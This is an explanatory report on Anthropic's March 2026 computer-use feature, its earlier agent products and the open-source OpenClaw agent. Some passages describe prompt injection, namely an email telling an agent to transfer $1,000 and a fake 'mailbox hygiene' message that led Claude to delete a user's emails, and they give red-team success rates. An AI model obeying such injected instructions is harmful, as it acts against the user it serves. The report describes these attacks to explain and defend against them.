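# Anthropic's March 2026 computer-use release and the OpenClaw agent

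## The two products and the claim that links them

On 23 March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, released a feature that lets Claude operate a customer's own computer. Claude looks at the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types in ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet or a calendar. Anthropic announced the feature in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) as a "research preview" for Pro and Max subscribers. The company uses that label for things it releases early, with known faults, to learn from their use. The feature worked only on macOS, according to a company message that ForkLog (2026) reproduced. Windows support followed on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). In Anthropic's demonstration video, a person running late for a meeting asks Claude from their phone to export a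 pitch deck as a PDF and attach it to the invitation. The phone connected to Claude through Dispatch, a feature released the week before.

News outlets immediately compared the release to OpenClaw, an open-source program that had become famous that winter for doing much the same kind of work. MacRumors called the feature "essentially Anthropic's version of OpenClaw" in *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Use Your Mac While You're Away*. CNBC's report said Anthropic was trying to "rival the viral OpenClaw", according to the opening reproduced in OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks*. Anthropic's post does not mention OpenClaw, but this proves little because companies rarely mention their competitors.

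### OpenClaw, Claude Code and Claude Cowork

OpenClaw is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, observes the results and continues until a task is done. It is free, and anyone may read and change its code. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. The user installs OpenClaw on a home computer or a rented server, then writes to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw's documentation lists developers, "power users" and teams as the intended audience. The everyday uses in its FAQ include summarizing the inbox and calendar, writing first drafts of emails, setting reminders and filling in web forms. Steinberger works at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and OpenAI donates to the foundation, but the foundation says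 in the FAQ that donors do not own or direct the project.

By March 2026 the program had an audience well beyond programmers. A photograph in a CNBC article by Vanian (2026), *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*, shows people queuing on 11 March at the Beijing headquarters of the search company Baidu to have it installed on their laptops. A week later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CNBC that OpenClaw was "definitely the next ChatGPT". Huang had a commercial interest in its success, because Nvidia sells the chips that run language models and agents use a great many of them. Still, the attention was real, and it peaked that month. By the end of August it had "cooled off substantially", according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, who linked to Google's search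 figures. Anthropic's release thus came out in March, when almost any new desktop agent would have been compared to OpenClaw.

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It began in the terminal, a window for typing commands, and it reads a project's files, edits them and runs the programs that check the result. Anthropic opened it to the public in May 2025. In February 2026 the company said that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. It said this rate had more than doubled since the start of January, and that the number of weekly users had doubled in the same six weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). So Anthropic already had a large and fast-growing agent business while OpenClaw was spreading.

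Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released on 12 January 2026, applies the same idea to office work. Claude can sort and rename files in a folder the user shares, turn screenshots into an expense spreadsheet, or draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes it as built "on the very same foundations" as Claude Code. Willison, in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, argued that Claude Code had always been a general agent "disguised as a developer tool" and lacked only an interface that would not put off non-developers. Anthropic first offered Cowork to Max subscribers with a Mac and extended it to the cheaper Pro plan four days later. The March release added computer use to both Cowork and Claude Code rather than introducing a third product.

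### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions. The harness provides the model with a list of available actions, carries out those specified in the model's output, and returns the results. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* calls the harness a "software scaffold" that manages context, tool use and control flow, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* makes the same distinction between model and harness. A harness can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task.

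Claude Code and OpenClaw are both harnesses. Claude Code comes with Anthropic's models, while OpenClaw has no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects, including Claude. A person who ran OpenClaw on Claude was therefore using a competitor to Anthropic's agents while paying for Anthropic's model.

The harness and the model work in a loop. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, goes through one with the request to fix the failing tests in a file. (Tests here are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.)

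1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read the faulty file and the file of tests, and the harness returns their contents.
3. The model asks for an edit to the code and for another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a short message saying that the fault is gone. The message contains no request for an action, so the loop ends.

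The model chooses each of those steps based on the last result, rather than following a list written in advance. This distinguishes an agent from an ordinary script, which would run the same commands whatever the results.

An agent can act on a computer in three main ways. The first is to use a direct link to a service, which Anthropic calls a connector. If a user asks what colleagues said this morning, Claude requests the messages from Slack, the office chat service, and gets them back as text. The second is to run commands and scripts, such as a few lines of code that rename 200 files by date. The third is to work through the screen. If a company keeps its stock figures in an old internal program that has no connector and accepts no commands, the agent can take a screenshot, find and click the search box, type a product name, and take another screenshot to see the result. People in the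 field call this third method computer use.

Using the screen is the most general of these methods and usually the worst. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them by clicking around in Slack takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Claude therefore tries a connector first and uses the screen when nothing better is available. Any comparison with OpenClaw has to account for this, because two agents can complete the same task by quite different methods.

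### Safety and payment

An agent that can rename files can also delete them. One protection is to run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Commands that go wrong there can damage the simulation, but the only part of the user's own system they can reach is the folders the user has shared. Pluto Security took apart the Mac version of Cowork for *Inside Claude Cowork* and found that its agent ran inside a virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. Computer use cannot have the same protection if it is meant to operate the programs a person already has open, since those programs are on the real machine. Anthropic states on its help page that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

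Agents also have a weakness that ordinary programs mostly lack. A model receives its user's request and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, message or file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the day's emails, one of which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000 to a stranger's account. The attack works only if the agent can both read material from outsiders and do something harmful, so removing either ability would make such attacks much harder. But people want both, and an assistant that reads and answers email has both, whether it is OpenClaw or Claude.

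The last basic difference is how users pay. A company can charge for its models by flat subscription or by the token, a piece of text often about the length of a short word. A subscriber pays the same amount each month for use up to a limit. In early 2026, Anthropic's Pro plan cost $20 a month and Max cost $100 or $200. Under per-token billing, the charge depends on how much text goes into and out of the model. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users supply an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's model, usually with per-token billing. Users with a powerful enough computer can instead run a free model at home.

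Agents make the difference large because the conversation grows with every turn of the loop, and the model has to process the whole history each time. Anthropic's developer guide gives a sample cost of $0.0312 for an agent that repairs some failing tests. At that price, $20 would buy about 640 repairs, more than most people need in a month. But an agent that checked a mailbox every half hour would run 1,440 times in 30 days, which would cost about $45 if each check cost as much as the sample repair. Heavier use therefore makes the subscription more attractive to the customer and less attractive to the company.

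### Three questions in the word "response"

Calling the March feature a response to OpenClaw could mean that OpenClaw caused Anthropic to build it, affected when Anthropic shipped it, or affected its design. These claims are separate because a company may plan a feature for years and then rush its release when a competitor does well, or keep to its schedule and borrow a detail. The early coverage did not distinguish between these claims. MacRumors' phrase was about likeness and CNBC's was about ambition, and neither described the order of events inside Anthropic.

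The most useful evidence on whether OpenClaw prompted Anthropic's release is a dated record of what Anthropic was doing before OpenClaw became well known. OpenClaw was not public until late November 2025, and few people had heard of it before late January 2026, so it cannot explain earlier work. HotHardware pointed out in *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Ability To Use Your Computer Like A Human* that the feature built on an ability Claude already had. That is some evidence of earlier work, but offering a tool to developers doesn't show that Anthropic already planned to put it on every subscriber's Mac. Testimony from the people who made the product would help more. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, gave some about Cowork, the January product. He said the company had watched customers use Claude Code for holiday research and slide decks, as VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic launches Cowork,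 a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*. Cherny was in a position to know, but an employee has reasons to prefer a story in which customers supplied the idea, and his account doesn't cover the March release.

The date is harder to establish, because we would need to know what the schedule would otherwise have been. An internal plan would show that, as would a statement from the team that it had moved faster than it intended. There is a report of this kind about Cowork. Every, in *Vibe Check*, reported that the team "accelerated the timeline" as more people took up Claude Code for tasks other than programming. So Anthropic could rush a product for its own reasons before OpenClaw was well known. Rough edges in the March release would be poor evidence of haste, since Anthropic said it was deliberately sharing the feature early, as it had with Cowork, and closeness in time is not much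 better evidence.

The way to test for influence on design is to compare features one at a time, with dates. A feature that appeared in OpenClaw first, was missing from Anthropic's earlier products and was rare elsewhere would suggest borrowing. Giving a computer tasks from a phone is a candidate, but the idea is obvious enough that two teams might well arrive at it separately. An odd detail common to both products would be stronger evidence than a broad resemblance. A company can also be influenced by a rival's faults and build something more cautious. MacRumors described Claude's version as "more locked down" because it requests access before it touches a new app. OpenClaw could be credited with that caution only if it was new, and Cowork was already asking its users before "any significant actions" in January.

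## October 2024 to January 2026: Anthropic teaches Claude to use a computer

Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer on 22 October 2024, thirteen months before Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic announced the ability as a public beta for developers and warned that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Ordinary subscribers could not switch it on. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that developers had to provide the computer themselves. Anthropic supplied only the model, and the developer's own program had to take the screenshots and move the mouse. Replit, which makes programming tools, was among the first companies to try it, for a feature that checks apps while Replit's own agent is still building them.

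### How the beta worked

The beta used the same loop as other agents, with pictures in place of text. Suppose a developer asks Claude to enter an address in an old order form. The developer's program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model works out from the picture what is open and what to do first, then replies with a structured request for an action, such as a left click 412 pixels from the left edge and 305 from the top. The program makes the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. If the cursor is now in the address field, the model asks the program to type the address. If the click missed, the model can try again. Anthropic's researchers saw Claude retry when something got in its way.

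The hard part was specifying where to click. A model can recognize a button and still be unable to give its position, because language models are bad at exact counting. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares the problem to asking a model how many A's are in "banana". Anthropic therefore trained Claude to count pixels across and down the screen, which it described as critical. Claude practiced on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access for safety reasons. The researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Without this transfer, Anthropic would have had to train Claude separately on each program a customer might own.

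The early version had obvious faults. Claude received screenshots rather than video, so it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. It struggled to scroll, drag and zoom. While Anthropic was recording its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. Another time, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

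Anthropic said in a post that it was releasing computer use in this rough state because its models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. It thought it better to face the safety problems now than to add the ability later to a more dangerous model. The same post predicted that computer use would become faster, more reliable and much easier to set up for people with less experience of software development. This shows that Anthropic was heading toward a consumer product, though it had not promised one, a year before it had OpenClaw to respond to.

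### One click in numbers

Coordinates identify a point only in a picture of known size, and the picture Claude receives is usually smaller than the screen. The Claude 4.6 models, current in March 2026, accept pictures of up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026). A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels (3,840 by 2,160), so the developer's program should shrink the screenshot before sending it. Anthropic suggests 1,280 by 720 as a starting point.

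That divides each side by three. If Claude places the address field at (412, 305) in the small picture, the program has to convert the position back before it clicks:

- across: 412 × 3,840 ÷ 1,280 = 1,236
- down: 305 × 2,160 ÷ 720 = 915

The correct click is at (1,236, 915). A program that skipped the conversion would click at (412, 305) on the real screen, far above and to the left of the target.

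A developer can also cause errors by sending too large a screenshot, which Anthropic's system shrinks without notice. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shrinks to roughly 1,430 by 804, so a button at (1,500, 900) in the original sits near (1,117, 670) in the version the model works from. If the program applies the model's coordinates to the original without converting them, the click lands 383 pixels too far left and 230 too high. According to Anthropic, this kind of mismatch is the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution.

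Converting the coordinates correctly does not restore the detail lost when the screenshot is shrunk. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen is about 5 pixels wide in the smaller image. If Claude is 3 pixels off the center in that image, the click lands 9 pixels off on the real screen and misses the box, whose edge is 8 pixels from its center. The 4.6 models can zoom in on part of the screen to see it in more detail, and a keyboard shortcut is sometimes more reliable than a click.

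Each screenshot also uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so a session with room for 200,000 tokens can fill up after about 110 screenshots. Developers have to drop older screenshots or replace them with a written summary, and a careless summary can leave out the user's instructions.

### OSWorld and Claude's scores

Anthropic has measured Claude's progress mainly with OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The tasks run in an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine and use real programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task, the agent must color the background of a picture green without changing the object in front. A script first prepares the virtual machine, for instance by opening the picture. The agent then works until it declares the task finished or impossible, or until it reaches the step limit, which was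 15 in the original experiments.

A second script scores the result by inspecting the machine's final state. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether they are gone, regardless of how the agent removed them. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent scores on those by recognizing this.

Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had not used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best model in the spring of 2024 completed 12.24%, with the help of a text list of the items on the screen. No model scored above 5.8% from screenshots alone, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored 2.42%. The October 2024 version of Claude scored 14.9% from screenshots, nearly double the next-best system, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. This was a big advance,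 but Claude was still a poor assistant because it failed most of the tasks.

In July 2025 the benchmark's makers released a repaired edition after working through about 300 reported problems, as they described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions had more than one sensible reading, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the scoring had to accept answers whether or not the empty line between them was double-spaced too.

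| Model | Released | OSWorld score | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 14.9% | Original |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 28.0% | Original |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 42.2% | Original |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 61.4% | Verified |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% | Verified |

The figure for Sonnet 3.7 comes from VentureBeat. Anthropic published the figures for Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* and the last figure when it announced its purchase of the start-up Vercept. The change of edition probably explains little of the rise. Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% when XLANG Lab ran it on the repaired tasks, close to the 42.2% that Anthropic had reported on the old ones, although a single model tested by two teams is weak evidence.

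The scores from 2024 and early 2025 do not show what a subscriber got in March 2026. By then Sonnet 4.6 was the default model in Cowork for Pro subscribers. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the model ranked 4th of 160 on the research group's general index at its release and has since dropped to joint 55th of 242.

The students scored close to 72.5%, but this doesn't establish that Sonnet 4.6 had reached human level, because they were new to the software and worked on the unrepaired tasks. Anthropic itself wrote that the model still lagged behind the most skilled human users. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks one by one and found that the benchmark is only partly a test of screen work. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short scripts. Its reviewers watched Sonnet 4 install a code library to fill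 in a spreadsheet it could have edited on screen. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about a tenth of the tasks, but it judged that much of the rise in scores across the field reflected better computer use.

Task length matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a Mac. Most of the benchmark's tasks take fewer than ten actions. If an agent completes each short task 72.5% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will complete four in a row only about 28% of the time. In a real job an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, but a high score on short tasks is still weak evidence that it can do an afternoon's work. A harder version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

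Claude's score had risen from 14.9% to 61.4% before OpenClaw's first version came out, so OpenClaw played no part in the period of fastest improvement. Anthropic then released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, five weeks before the Mac feature. If the company had been waiting for a model good enough for subscribers, it would have had a reason to release the feature in March regardless of OpenClaw.

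### Claude in Chrome

Subscribers first got a version of this ability in the browser. On 26 August 2025 Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension with 1,000 customers on the Max plan. Claude could see the page the user was on, click its buttons and fill in its forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* said the company's staff had used early versions to schedule meetings, draft email replies and handle routine expense reports.

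An agent in someone's own browser can act through every account that person is logged in to, so Anthropic restricted the pilot. Users decided which websites Claude could visit. Claude asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from some kinds of site, including financial services. Users could choose a more autonomous mode in which Claude asked less often, but some checks remained.

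Anthropic also attacked the extension with 123 prompt injection test cases. Without the new defenses, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading a fake message from the user's employer that asked for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. The defenses stopped that attack and reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%. Two days before the pilot, the programmer Simon Willison had predicted that the whole idea of putting an agent in a browser extension was "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated the warning but credited Anthropic with spending most of its announcement on the risks.

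In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and made the extension available to all Max subscribers. By then it was using a tougher test, in which an automated attacker combined known tricks and had 100 attempts at each target. These attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved ones. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. The risk is meaningful for a product that reads emails from strangers because an attacker can send the same malicious message to thousands of people at almost no cost.

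Three months before OpenClaw was public, Anthropic already had a consumer product, the extension, that asked for access site by site. The Mac feature later followed the same design by asking for permission app by app.

### Claude Cowork

Felix Rieseberg, who works on Cowork, gave the fullest account of its origin in an early 2026 Latent Space interview, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. Like Cherny, he traced it to customers who used Claude Code for work other than programming, such as managing expenses, filling out receipts and organizing notes. He said their numbers grew during December. Some were uncomfortable in a terminal but used it anyway. Anthropic wanted to "capitalize on that" and also to reach people who would never open a terminal.

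The team built Cowork in about ten days, with engineers directing several copies of Claude Code that wrote the code. Rieseberg qualified this widely repeated figure, saying that Anthropic had been making prototypes for "easily a year and a half". They were all aimed at moving people from asking Claude questions to giving it tasks, he said, and Cowork combined their best pieces. He compared it to building a website, where nobody counts the time that went into the ready-made components. One of the older prototypes, by a colleague, had looked much like Cowork and led to the idea of skills.

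That would date the first prototypes to about the second half of 2024. Rieseberg, like Cherny, has an interest in an account in which rivals played no part, and he was speaking after OpenClaw had become famous. But the order of events supports him, and Cowork's main components were products customers could already use. His account is weaker as evidence about the March release, because prototypes for handing over tasks may not have involved control of the user's screen.

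In *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Cowork could threaten dozens of start-ups. Willison tried it on a folder of blog drafts, asking which recent ones were closest to publication. Claude found 46 files from the last three months, searched his site 44 times to see which had already appeared, and returned a useful short list, though one item on it had been published elsewhere. Anthropic extended Cowork to its Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February.

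The main technical difference between Cowork and Claude Code was Cowork's virtual machine. Willison found that on the Mac it ran on Apple's virtualization software. Anthropic used a virtual machine partly for safety, since it protected the user's files and let Anthropic control which parts of the internet Claude could reach.

Rieseberg considered what the virtual machine let Claude do just as important. An agent that writes scripts needs programming tools such as Python, which most people's computers lack and many employers forbid installing. Inside the virtual machine, Claude could install whatever it needed. Otherwise, Cowork would have had to ask a lawyer or a marketing manager to approve installing software they had never heard of. Rieseberg thought such questions protect nobody, because users either cannot judge the script or soon stop reading it. The podcast's hosts called this approval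 fatigue. A virtual machine lets Cowork ask less often, because fewer of Claude's actions can do lasting harm.

The virtual machine made the program larger and slower to start. Users complained that it seemed to take up ten gigabytes of disk space, which Rieseberg blamed partly on the way macOS reports file sizes, and one of the hosts said it could take 30 seconds to start. The virtual machine also didn't solve the problem of prompt injection. On its help page, Anthropic still advised people to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of non-programmers.

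Because it worked on a separate machine, Claude also had no access to most of what was on the user's screen. In January Cowork could read and write files in shared folders, use connectors, and work in web pages if the user added the Chrome extension, but it could not operate a spreadsheet program or a company's old stock system on the Mac itself. Rieseberg said in the same interview that he did not think Claude was far from using a person's actual computer effectively. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic had no such product for subscribers.

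## November 2025 to February 2026: OpenClaw spreads, and how it works

OpenClaw began as a small program for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages. Steinberger had spent thirteen years on PSPDFKit, the PDF software company he founded. After a break, he returned to programming to experiment with language models. In a post on the OpenClaw site, he called the first version a weekend project. He published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, short for "WhatsApp relay". By the next day it could reply automatically, so a user could send a message from a phone and get a language model's answer in the same chat.

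Willison (2026) recovered the later names and their dates from old versions of the project's README, the page that introduces a program's code. Warelay became CLAWDIS on 3 December, CLAWDBOT on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The README described the project as a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents" in early December and as a "Personal AI Assistant" from 19 December. Steinberger started with the messaging and built the assistant behind it over about four weeks.

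### The trademark complaint

Steinberger called his own assistant Clawd, a pun on Claude and a lobster's claw. OpenClaw's *The Lore of CLAWDIS* (2025), a page from early December, introduced the character as "born from Claude's weights", meaning that it ran on Anthropic's model. The program was named after the character, and Anthropic objected to the name in January.

The company's email arrived at 5 a.m. on 27 January, according to OpenClaw's half-comic history. By 6:14 Steinberger had settled on Moltbot, because lobsters molt to grow. In the rush he renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake, and bots took the old name within minutes. Bots also took the X handle the project had just given up, and its new holder posted a cryptocurrency wallet address there.

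Steinberger wrote that Anthropic's legal team had "politely asked us to reconsider" the name, and added "Fair enough". Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that the company wanted to avoid confusion with Claude. TechCrunch's *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network* used a harsher phrase, "legal challenge", and noted that Anthropic declined to comment. Steinberger changed the name again three days later by his own choice, because he had never liked Moltbot. This time he had someone search for existing trademarks, and he asked OpenAI for permission to use the word "Open".

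Someone at Anthropic knew about the project by the date of the email, which was sent fifteen days after the company released Cowork and eight weeks before it released computer use for the Mac. Some Anthropic engineers had probably heard of the program earlier, since it was popular among Claude users. The complaint is not evidence that Anthropic saw OpenClaw as a competitor, because lawyers protecting a brand name would have sent the same email whatever the product teams were planning.

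### GitHub stars and Moltbook

Steinberger published the code on GitHub, where users can mark a project with a star. When he announced the final name at the end of January, OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars, and its website had drawn two million visitors in a week. Willison (2026) put the count at 196,000 on 15 February, and it reached 247,000 on 2 March. According to a report that Tsai (2026) quoted, it passed 250,000 a day later and overtook React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. That made OpenClaw the most-starred software project on GitHub, excluding pages that only collect links.

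Those counts work out to about 6,000 new stars a day in the first half of February and about 3,400 a day in the second half. Interest was still very high in late February, but the fastest growth was over. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and many people who starred the project never installed it.

Some of the attention came from Moltbook, an internet forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened it on 28 January, the day after OpenClaw's first forced name change. Most of the agents on it ran on OpenClaw. They wrote about philosophy, religion and their owners, and screenshots of their posts spread widely. Reporters soon found that people had prompted many of the most striking posts. In early February the forum had about 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to about 17,000 people.

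Moltbook helped OpenClaw spread, but it can't explain the program's rise. OpenClaw was already popular enough to attract Anthropic's lawyers before the forum existed, and it passed 100,000 stars within about two days of the forum's opening. In early February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Moltbook might be a passing fad "but OpenClaw is not".

By 15 February, OpenClaw had 10,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, from 600 contributors, according to Willison. That is about 120 changes a day since the first version, a pace that was possible partly because Steinberger had language models write code for him. A vague Super Bowl commercial promoted AI.com, a site whose founder advertised an "easy-to-use and secure" version of OpenClaw, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name there.

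### Steinberger joins OpenAI

On the weekend of 14 and 15 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking with the major AI labs, which gave him access to unreleased research. He could see OpenClaw becoming a large company, but he had already run a company for thirteen years and did not want to run another. He next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he thought would need more work on safety and access to the newest models. Meta had reportedly also made him an offer.

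Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenAI expected the work to quickly become central to its products. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenClaw would move to a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support. OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's author, and anyone could still copy and change the code, although some users called this an acquisition.

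Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy* (2026) pointed out how odd it was for Anthropic that OpenAI hired the programmer after the craze had drawn attention to Claude, the model the program was originally named after. In January, OpenClaw was an independent project whose users paid for a great deal of Claude usage. From mid-February its author was building personal agents for OpenAI, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to offer one of its own. The Mac release came five weeks later. That is little time to develop a new product, but the hire could have sped up work already under way.

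### What OpenClaw could do, and when

OpenClaw's current documentation describes many features that did not exist that winter. The dates below come from OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), old README headings and dated copies of the documentation. Each feature existed by the date given, and some may be slightly older.

| Date | Capability |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Automatic replies on WhatsApp |
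| 28 November | Heartbeat, a timer that starts the agent without a message |
| 8 December | Telegram |
| 19 December | Gateway as the central process, with a companion app for the Mac |
| 21 December | Skills |
| 27 December | Built-in tools for the browser and for scheduled jobs, a choice of model for each conversation, Discord |
| 3 January 2026 | Signal and iMessage, continuous spoken conversation |
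| 4 January | A sandbox for separate conversations |
| 12 January | Daily and long-term memory files |
| 31 January | A setting in the Mac app for screen control through a separate program |

OpenClaw differs from a chat window because of its gateway, a single process that runs all the time on the user's computer or rented server and holds the connections to every chat app. OpenClaw's *Gateway Architecture* (2026), dated 22 January, lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web page. The Mac app and the command line only connect to the gateway, so closing them does not stop the agent. Phones and other computers can also connect as "nodes", which give the agent access to features such as a device's camera or location.

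People already had the chat apps on their phones, so they didn't have to learn a new program. They could message the agent while they were out, as they would a friend, and it could message them first if it had something to report.

From late December, users could select a model for each conversation and add other suppliers. A version in early January could search for free models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and could switch to a substitute if the first choice failed. The January release under the final name added two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Many users still preferred Claude. A machine-learning researcher wrote in Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) that everything worked "dramatically better" with Claude Opus. With OpenAI's Codex, the agent kept asking for permission, for instance to download a file the researcher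 had just told it to download. The researcher suspected that Steinberger had written OpenClaw's instructions with Claude in mind.

### One message from phone to reply

A tenant on a train might message OpenClaw on WhatsApp to ask how much notice their lease requires, when the lease is a PDF on a computer at home. OpenClaw's *Agent Loop (Clawdbot)* (2026), from 19 January, describes what happens to such a message.

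1. The gateway at home receives the message, because it is linked to the tenant's WhatsApp account. It works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts the task in a queue. Each conversation runs one task at a time, so that two tasks can't change the same files or history at once.
2. OpenClaw assembles the text that the model will see. This includes OpenClaw's standard instructions, the available skills, files about the agent and its owner, the conversation so far and the new question.
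3. The gateway sends all of this to the chosen model, say Claude, over the internet. Claude replies with a request to run a command that searches the Documents folder for PDFs with "lease" in the name.
4. OpenClaw runs the command on the home computer and returns the result, which is one file. Claude asks for a second command to extract the text, and OpenClaw runs that too.
5. Claude finds the clause and writes that the lease requires two months' notice. Since this reply requests no further action, the loop ends.
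6. The gateway sends the answer to WhatsApp and saves the exchange to disk. By default OpenClaw would have stopped the task if it had lasted more than ten minutes.

The second step matters because the model retains nothing between calls. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this step the "most consequential engineering decision" in such a system. If OpenClaw leaves out the tenant's earlier message about moving in June, Claude can't mention that the notice is due in April.

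Steinberger advertised the arrangement with the words "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." That is only partly right for most users. The files and history stay on the user's machine, but in this example the text of the lease went to Anthropic. To keep it at home, the tenant would have had to run a model there too.

### Memory, skills and self-started runs

OpenClaw's memory consists of ordinary text files that the user can open and edit. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) describes the 12 January version, in which the agent adds notes to a new file each day and reads today's and yesterday's files when a conversation starts. A separate file holds facts worth keeping for longer. OpenClaw loads this file only in the owner's private conversation, so the agent doesn't bring personal facts into a group chat. Anything the agent has not written down is lost once it drops out of the conversation history.

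Other files describe the agent's character, its tools and its owner. The Hugging Face researcher counted seven and found that the agent updated them unasked, including a long description of the researcher's habits and priorities. When the agent kept repeating itself while fixing a script, the researcher told it to take notes on what it had already tried. The agent saved this as a rule and mostly followed it. The harness included the rule in the text it sent the model each time, so the model itself didn't change.

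Skills, the folders of instructions for particular kinds of task, work in a similar way. From 21 December, OpenClaw could use skills that came with it, skills the user had installed, and skills in the agent's own working folder. In early January, it gained skills for the task managers Trello and Things and for Apple's Notes and Reminders. Users could share skills with each other, which made the program more useful but also gave attackers a way in.

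OpenClaw differed most clearly from a chatbot in that it could start work by itself. The first form of this feature, the heartbeat, dates from the project's first week. By default, the gateway sends the model a message every 30 minutes as though the user had written it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) records the version of 7 January, in which this message tells the agent to read a checklist, consider unfinished tasks and "checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed phrase, a convention already present in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025) from late December. An owner waiting for an important email could add it to the checklist and hear from the agent only when the email arrived.

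Scheduled jobs are for tasks with a set time, such as a summary of the day's appointments at seven each morning. From 27 December, a new Gmail message could also start a run. The heartbeat, scheduled jobs and Gmail trigger were available before Anthropic released Cowork, so they belong in any comparison of the two companies' designs, even though they don't involve controlling the screen.

### How OpenClaw acted on a computer

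In early 2026 OpenClaw did most of its work through shell commands, the instructions a person would type in a terminal, and short scripts that the model wrote as needed. These let it move files, install programs, convert a recording or call an online service. Commands ran directly on the machine unless the user set up the sandbox, which used Docker to isolate programs from the rest of the machine.

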